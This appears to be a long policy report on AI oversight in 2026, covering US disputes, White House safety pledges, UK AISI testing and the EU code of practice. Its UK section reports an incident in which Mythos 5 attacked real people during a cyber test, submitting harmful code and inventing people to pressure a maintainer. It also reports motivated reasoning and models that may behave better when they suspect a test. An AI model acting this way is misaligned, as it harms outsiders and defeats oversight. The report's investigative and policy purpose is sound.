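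On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). There is no sign of a decision since.

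### Leverage over a supplier

Losing its $200 million agreement would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. The company told Lin's court that the designation and the related bans could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions", at least 20 times as much, and the government didn't rebut the estimate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. The government could therefore do far more damage than an ordinary customer who cancels a contract.

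The government used this leverage to try to remove limits on its own conduct. Michael's memo raised a genuine safety question about whether a model that nobody fully understands might contain hidden biases or backdoors. But the department produced no test showing such a flaw in Claude, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. It also dropped its claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation.

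The punishment may have interrupted safety work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic's partner on safeguards against nuclear misuse, issued stop-work orders to the company and told its own teams to pause projects that used Claude. Lin's order doesn't identify the projects.

A laboratory that depends on government contracts has a reason to accommodate the government. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. It is only an inference that a laboratory would hide a dangerous test result or stay quiet about a bad policy. Anthropic refused the department's terms with billions of dollars at stake, though a smaller or less stubborn company might have accepted them.

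Dependence affects the government too. Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable" threat, yet the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. Either officials didn't believe the warning, or they needed the models enough to accept the risk. In both cases, a bad finding had less effect than it should have. There is no evidence that military testers have suppressed a fault in Claude to keep using it, but an agency that would struggle to replace a model has a reason to hide its faults.

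### What the courts could check

Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued, when the government had to file its reasons. The government put the whole record on the public docket, and its lawyers admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin blocked that order 17 days after Anthropic sued. By contrast, Commerce never had to publicly defend its evidence for the June export directive.

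But judges often defer to the government on national security. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation partly because it didn't want to manage how the department obtained AI during a war. The court compared that concern with "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk.

The courts could check whether officials had followed the law without deciding whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. The department may have tested that, but neither it nor CAISI appears to have published a finding.

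## Pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive signed a safety accord with President Trump at the White House, as did five other companies. Four days earlier, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic and four of the other signatories had made similar promises to the Biden White House in 2023, and researchers have since checked how well companies kept them.

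### Eight promises in 2023

Seven companies made the first commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, including Nvidia and IBM, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe eight commitments:

1. Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming.
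2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from theft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them can run it without the developer's filters.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publicly report what models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests.
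7. Research the risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students and workers benefit from it.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

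In May 2024, leading developers also agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but not whether its staff follow it.

### How well the companies kept them

The White House never defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For each of the 16 companies, they considered only evidence the company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team discussed the rest.

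The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Even the 53% overall average is inflated by the watermarking commitment, which averaged 92% partly because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for it. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%.

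Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual company scores.) The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding people who report flaws, and half the companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and they got that point for the testing agreements they signed with CAISI in August 2024.

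A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. But secrecy can't fully explain the low scores on model weight security, since at least one company had published enough to satisfy each indicator.

The method can also score companies too generously. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a company's constructive step even if its other conduct contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study had no baseline, so it can't show whether a company did anything because of the pledge.

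OpenAI's high score shows how little published documents may reveal about what happens inside a company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report from September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety concerns raised by people inside the company months before its models started breaking into other systems. Those events came after the study's cut-off, so they don't make the score wrong. But one of the five points OpenAI missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams.

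### The accord of September 2026

The *Times* story appeared on the day of the new accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

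Trump signed the new accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All of these companies except xAI had also signed in 2023, and those five averaged 71% in Wang and colleagues' study. Microsoft and Amazon, which were in the first group to sign in 2023, did not sign the new accord.

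The text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, among other risks, and should ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
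2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond a test environment.

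The accord contains one cautious sentence on legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes it, along with Trump's remark that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Trump called the accord "morally binding". He told reporters that frontier models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. That is a fair description of the problem, but it could equally be an argument for giving government testers more money.

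| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 at first, 16 in the end | 6 |
| Checks inside the company | Internal red-teaming | Monitoring, a team that checks it and a board committee |
| Checks by outsiders | External red-teaming, rewards for reporting flaws | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Information for the government | Share information about risks | Not among the four steps |
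| Information for the public | Report abilities, limits and safety tests | Not among the four steps |
| Protection of model weights | Included | Not named in the four steps |
| Later law | Commitments last until regulations cover the same issues | Codifying the steps "may make sense" |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one important way. Its auditors and board committees could do some of the monitoring of whether companies keep their promises, which nobody arranged in 2023. But a company could carry out all four of the accord's steps without telling the government or the public anything. The 2023 commitments remained in place after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, so five of the accord's six signatories are still committed to publishing safety results, though someone would have to hold them to it.

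### What the accord leaves open

The four steps resemble how listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But in accounting, laws and professional standards settle several matters that the accord leaves to the AI companies.

The accord doesn't define who counts as independent. The auditor could be a large accounting firm, a security company or a small research group whose staff used to work at the laboratory. The laboratory will hire and presumably pay the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Desai (2026), who runs an assessment firm that sells this kind of service, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Accreditation rules would probably help the firm against cheaper competitors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor similarly argues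 that a credible market would protect both the public and careful auditors whom careless ones would otherwise undercut. Both have a commercial interest, but the US Congress had the same worry after Enron collapsed and created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

The accord also sets no standard for the audit. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they will help write the standards that their own auditors apply. The standard matters because the auditor assesses whether the controls work, and a control can work perfectly while covering too little. In the Larkfield example, an auditor could truthfully certify that the block on the attacks in the memo worked, even though the model could still attack water plants.

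The auditor's report goes to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes the problems. The accord provides no penalty for leaving them unfixed. A listed company has to publish its auditor's opinion on its accounts, but the accord doesn't require the company to publish this report or show it to CAISI or Congress, so people outside the company may never find out if problems remain.

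Other laws might fill part of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promised an audit and then faked one. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI but, as Duball points out, left out the trade commission.

### From the signing to December

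At the signing, Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was still considering the second idea, which it describes as a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force, which CBS News covered in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, heads the force. The commission oversees the auditing of listed companies, so Clayton should know how an audit can go wrong. The ten-person committee doesn't seem to have appeared under that name. The force may have replaced it, but the White House doesn't appear to have explained how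 they are related.

By early November Trump had formally established the force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks. The administration still hadn't said how it would monitor whether the companies carried out the accord, according to ABC News.

The accord became more specific around the start of December, when officials from the task force met all six companies, as the Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. As of 6 December, no company appears to have named an auditor under the accord or published an audit report.

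The deadlines are an improvement on 2023, when there were none, because journalists can easily notice a missed deadline even if the White House says nothing. But the order of the dates is odd. The companies could choose their auditors before they settle the standards for the controls those auditors will examine, and a careful auditor would want to see the standards before agreeing to the job.

### What the 2023 pledges achieved

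Companies can sign voluntary pledges faster than Congress can pass laws, as defenders of the pledges argue, and Congress still hasn't passed a comparable law three years after the first companies signed. But the companies took much longer to keep their promises than to sign them. On the same day in July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promised to share information about risks with governments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements 13 months later, while Google and Microsoft didn't agree to CAISI testing until May 2026, almost three years after the promise.

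A second argument is that pledges lead companies to develop safety practices. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that has published guidance partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Its six members at the end of 2024 were the six highest scorers in the study, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. The forum's guidance may have helped, but companies that already took safety seriously were also more likely to join. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the first seven signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better from the start.

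This supports the critics' claim that pledges restate what companies already do. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before it pledged to do such testing. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. The 2026 accord also overlaps with what companies were already doing. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, and NPR notes that the companies were already taking some of the agreed measures in some form or had previously promised them. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, so a company can sometimes regulate itself without an accord.

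A pledge that restates an existing practice can still be useful if it makes the practice harder to drop. Nobody has shown that the 2023 pledges did this, and the study couldn't, because it scored the companies only once. Repeating the scoring every year would at least show when a company stopped publishing something.

Pledges can also become law, as their defenders say. In October 2023, three months after the first companies signed, Biden issued an executive order that covered some of the same issues and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. In 2025 California required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, much as companies had promised in Seoul. OpenAI now lists the White House commitments among the building blocks of a federal framework. A company can hardly call a rule unworkable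 after promising to follow it, but this also gives companies a reason to promise only what they would accept as law.

The critics' other claim, that pledges reduce the pressure on legislators, is hard to prove from the events of 2023. Biden's White House was already preparing its executive order when it announced the first commitments, so the pledges didn't stop the executive branch from acting. Congress didn't pass a similar law, but it had many other reasons not to, and nobody can say what it would have done without the pledges.

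The claim is more plausible for 2026. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, who had joined the meeting, told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, described the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. But Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, and in November Amodei published a plan for legislation, so signing hasn't stopped every company from seeking further measures.

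The signatories have reason to fear more than persuasion from the government, which had forced Anthropic's best models offline in June. But a bad audit wouldn't necessarily lead to similar action, since officials might never see it.

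## The UK AI Security Institute and its access to American models

In 2026, the public has had to rely mostly on Britain for detailed government findings on American models. UK AISI has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests, and nearly all of those companies are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google.

### How Britain became a tester

Britain started early and spent more than any other country. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Comparisons with CAISI's budget by the Associated Press and Transformer imply that UK AISI now gets between $80 million and $90 million a year. It also has more than three times CAISI's staff.

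The institute used the money to hire people who had built frontier models. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until recently, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kwak would see a risk of cultural capture here, but Irving at least seems willing to criticise his former employers. In October 2026 he told the *Guardian* that AI companies couldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

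UK AISI also draws on expertise from British intelligence that laboratories can't easily buy. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, helps the institute design its hacking tests.

The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised a law that would make the laboratories' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Two years later the institute is still a directorate, so ministers could stop it from publishing about as easily as the White House paused CAISI's reports, though there is no sign that they have.

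### From promises to memoranda

The laboratories were slow to do what they had agreed to at Bletchley Park. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading laboratory to have given the institute some form of pre-release access. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. The institute published its first results in May 2024, covering five models that were already public and identifying them only by colour names. Six months later it was testing a new Claude model before release with its American counterpart.

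The British government has since signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). The memoranda aren't legally binding, and much of their content is unrelated to testing. Anthropic and the government agreed to explore using Claude in public services. OpenAI agreed to explore investing in British data centres and to share technical information with UK AISI. Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its research tools.

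UK AISI has a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind, under which they share models, data and ideas and publish some work jointly. Microsoft said in May 2026 that it had also signed an agreement with the institute, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

Like the minister in the Larkfield example, British ministers have a reason to avoid quarrelling with a company that lets the institute test its models, because the same company may be deciding where to build a data centre. The institute's published work suggests that this hasn't yet made it timid.

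### What the testers get

UK AISI often gets more access than customers do. Companies switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, as they often do for CAISI. For one investigation in 2026, the institute could read the full reasoning each model wrote while working, whereas users often see only a summary. It also sometimes gets models early. UK AISI tested an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.5 to find out whether the model would misbehave given the chance.

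Time is much scarcer. The institute had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. In the main hacking test, a typical successful run took more than 15 hours. Testers can run many copies at once, but four days allow only about six such runs in a row. That limits how often they can look at a result, change the test and try again.

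The testers also lack information about how companies train their models. UK AISI can measure how a model behaves but often has to guess why.

Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the detailed terms of testing, so outsiders don't know whether a company can demand changes to a report or veto it. The investigation of the July incident gives some idea of what happens in practice. UK AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings before publishing separately. They also agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts while a larger group saw redacted ones.

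### The July incident

In late July 2026 the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how well a model can hack. It ran seven models 122 times in total. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and discovered that a model had been acting on the real internet. The institute shut down all the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

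In 10 of the 122 runs, models acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs.

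The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and accepted part of the blame. It had given the models open internet access, hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring designed to catch this behaviour as it happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed.

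Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise, and UK AISI wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before it submitted the code, and inserted as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

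With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still continued attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad, and the clearly bad ones all supported continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning".

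They next put eight models through 100 invented scenarios to see how common the behaviour was.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
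| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column makes GPT-5.5's zero less reassuring, because a more capable model with the same inclinations might get past the obstacles. The newer Claude models' low scores are also hard to interpret, because those models often suspected that someone was testing their conduct, while Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. The newer Claude models may have better values or may just be better at recognising a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which. GPT-6 Astra's 32% has a different problem, since the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake.

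Few other cases of government testing have given outsiders as much to check as this one. UK AISI was investigating an accident in its own laboratory, so it had an interest in blaming the model, while Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test. Yet the institute published a list of its own mistakes, and Anthropic publicly called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute is also sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for independent review.

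The clearest effects were on the institute itself. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By early August it had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

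An effect on the model is harder to find. Anthropic told reporters in August that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic was already limiting Mythos 5 to invited partners. It doesn't seem to have restricted the model further because of the incident, and no British official could have required it to.

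### The December test

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find, and its designers followed many practices that security experts recommend to real companies.

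GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in June, failed every time. A successful run typically cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. If its true success rate were 78%, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a streak (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), though even a 78% success rate would be alarming at that cost.

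During the test, OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Despite these limits, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that OpenAI's models improved a great deal at hacking within a few months.

The result confirmed OpenAI's own rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for hacking, a level defined in the company's safety rules, which it had announced when it launched the model in November. A government test that agrees with a company is still useful, because otherwise the public would have to trust the company's rating. But UK AISI published on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, too late for outsiders to use its findings to argue for a delay.

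The findings were more useful to defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. They may not have long, because UK AISI has estimated that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anybody will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the spring or early summer of 2027, and could then remove its safeguards.

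UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions plans to test other laboratories' models. For now, the public can't compare OpenAI's models with the best from Anthropic or Google on this range.

### Washington asks to go first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross, who runs that office, was also among the officials behind the pause in CAISI's public reports.

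A senior official told Politico that the US government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and also, more bluntly, "Because they're American companies". Securing American systems first is reasonable if a new model can find flaws in software the US government uses.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, announcing that the model was available only to a group of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to include others. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model. OpenAI declined to comment, and no public evidence shows whether it withheld anything.

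The White House seems to have made a request, although Butcher calls it an order. But after the June suspension, and with its case against the Pentagon still in court, Anthropic had little reason to start another dispute on Britain's behalf.

The administration soon reversed the request, according to an 11 October *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher adds that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had privately lobbied for the reversal, and that it covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

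Access has at least partly resumed. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November. Järviniemi and colleagues' tests of Mythos 5.1 show that the institute eventually got that model too, but not that Anthropic has resumed sharing new models before release. It is also unclear whether American agencies still get access first. If they do, and a company launches a model as soon as their 30-day review ends, British testers could have permission to test it early but no time to do so.

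The interruption probably did Britain little harm, because UK AISI had paused its riskiest hacking tests for most of September anyway. A longer one would have been much more serious, and a permanent one would have deprived the public of its best source of government findings about unreleased American models. The institute and the laboratories had not broken an agreement or had a dispute. A third party could interrupt the testing because no law required it to continue.

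### A British law or an international agreement

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election but hasn't introduced a bill to create them. When British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind in 2025 of breaking a safety promise, they could do little more than write the company a letter. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill.

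The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his plan for Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

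There is a good argument for Burnham's order. The September request came from a foreign government, and a British statute can't bind the White House. If Washington issued another formal directive like June's, a company might have to choose between breaking American law and withdrawing its model from Britain. Most would probably withdraw, since Britain is a much smaller market. A British bill might also annoy an administration that had just agreed to restore the institute's access.

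But the September request doesn't seem to have been a formal directive. If British law had required Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1 before offering it to British customers, the company would have had a reason to refuse the request, or at least to ask the White House to negotiate openly with the British government. A law could also fix problems unrelated to the US government by guaranteeing testers several weeks with a model and some information about its training, protecting their right to publish, and letting a regulator delay a British release after a bad finding.

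Giving UK AISI legal powers could make laboratories less frank with it, and it has learned a lot from companies that chose to cooperate. Parliament could reduce that risk by giving the powers to a separate regulator and leaving UK AISI to do the testing.

The compact is still a proposal, and the G20 cannot enforce one. The United States is a member, and President Trump has promised not to limit AI development. To get his agreement, Britain may have to accept wording so general that the White House accord already satisfies it.

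Burnham can start on a law before finishing the compact. According to Butcher, Burnham's government already plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to require companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. That duty would apply to companies that AI models might be used to attack, but the laboratories that build the models could still stop giving them to UK AISI.

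## The EU code of practice: cooperation backed by law

The European Union started with a law, whereas Britain hired skilled testers but gave them no legal power over the laboratories. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice offers them a way to comply. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

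Any company that offers such a model in the EU must document it, summarise its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", broadly those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to CSET, the companies that make these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

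A duty to "evaluate" a model could mean an afternoon of tests or six months of them. The code's safety and security chapter is meant to settle what such duties require.

### What the safety chapter requires

A company that signs the chapter first writes a framework for managing risk. In it, the company defines tiers of risk, decides how much risk it will accept, and describes the protections it would need at each tier. It also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. This estimate could give officials months of warning, which they can't get from testing a model shortly before launch. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires the company to give an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of confirming it.

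Before it puts a model on the market, the company goes through four steps:

1. Identify the risks. These must include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model.
2. Analyse each risk, partly by testing the model.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, add protections and start again.

The company itself makes the decision in the third step, using criteria it wrote. It has to justify those criteria to the AI Office but doesn't need the office's approval to launch.

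The developer also has to send the AI Office a report before launching a model, covering the risks it found and what it did about them, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). In the Larkfield example, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with attacks on water plants. If it had blocked only the attacks in the ministry's memo, officials could have challenged that written explanation.

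Independent outsiders must normally evaluate the model too. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few groups can test a frontier model. The AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence evaluators should have, and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

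If a model causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days to report it. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice*. Companies also have to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because otherwise they may have overwritten the evidence by the time they notice an incident. Reporting an incident doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

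Another commitment requires a company to decide who within it is responsible for overseeing, owning and monitoring risk, and for checking that the controls work. This resembles the four layers of checks in the White House accord, which came 14 months later. The commitment's wording evidently left room for doubt, because in October 2026 the Commission published a report on how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

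The public sees much less than the AI Office does. EU law requires officials to keep companies' confidential information secret, and companies need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from over 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Markus Anderljung, whose earlier work on outside scrutiny is the basis for most of the five tests, helped write the safety chapter. The experts went through three drafts and missed a May 2025 deadline before the Commission published the final version on 10 July.

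The laboratories had more chances to influence the experts than most participants did. Because model providers would have to follow the code, the Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that this gave large technology companies privileged access and led to a weaker code.

Some changes between drafts fit that complaint. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators, which would have given officials something to measure, though according to the draft, sharper reporting commitments replaced them. It contained 16 commitments for the most advanced models, while the final version has ten. But merging two commitments lowers the count without reducing what companies must do, and companies can satisfy a badly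 chosen indicator without making a model safer.

A more substantial change concerned which risks companies must assess. The third draft let them choose whether to assess some risks, such as large-scale discrimination, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected. The final version requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they draw up their list of risks, but discrimination isn't among the four risks that every company must analyse.

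CCIA Europe, which represents Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and other large firms, complained that the code imposed a disproportionate burden, as Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported the day after the code was published. Complaints from both sides don't show that the code strikes the right balance, because a lobbyist who has already weakened a rule still has a reason to call it too strict.

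### Who signed and what refusal costs

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories, among them Anthropic and the French company Mistral. None of the Chinese companies whose models CAISI has assessed was on the list.

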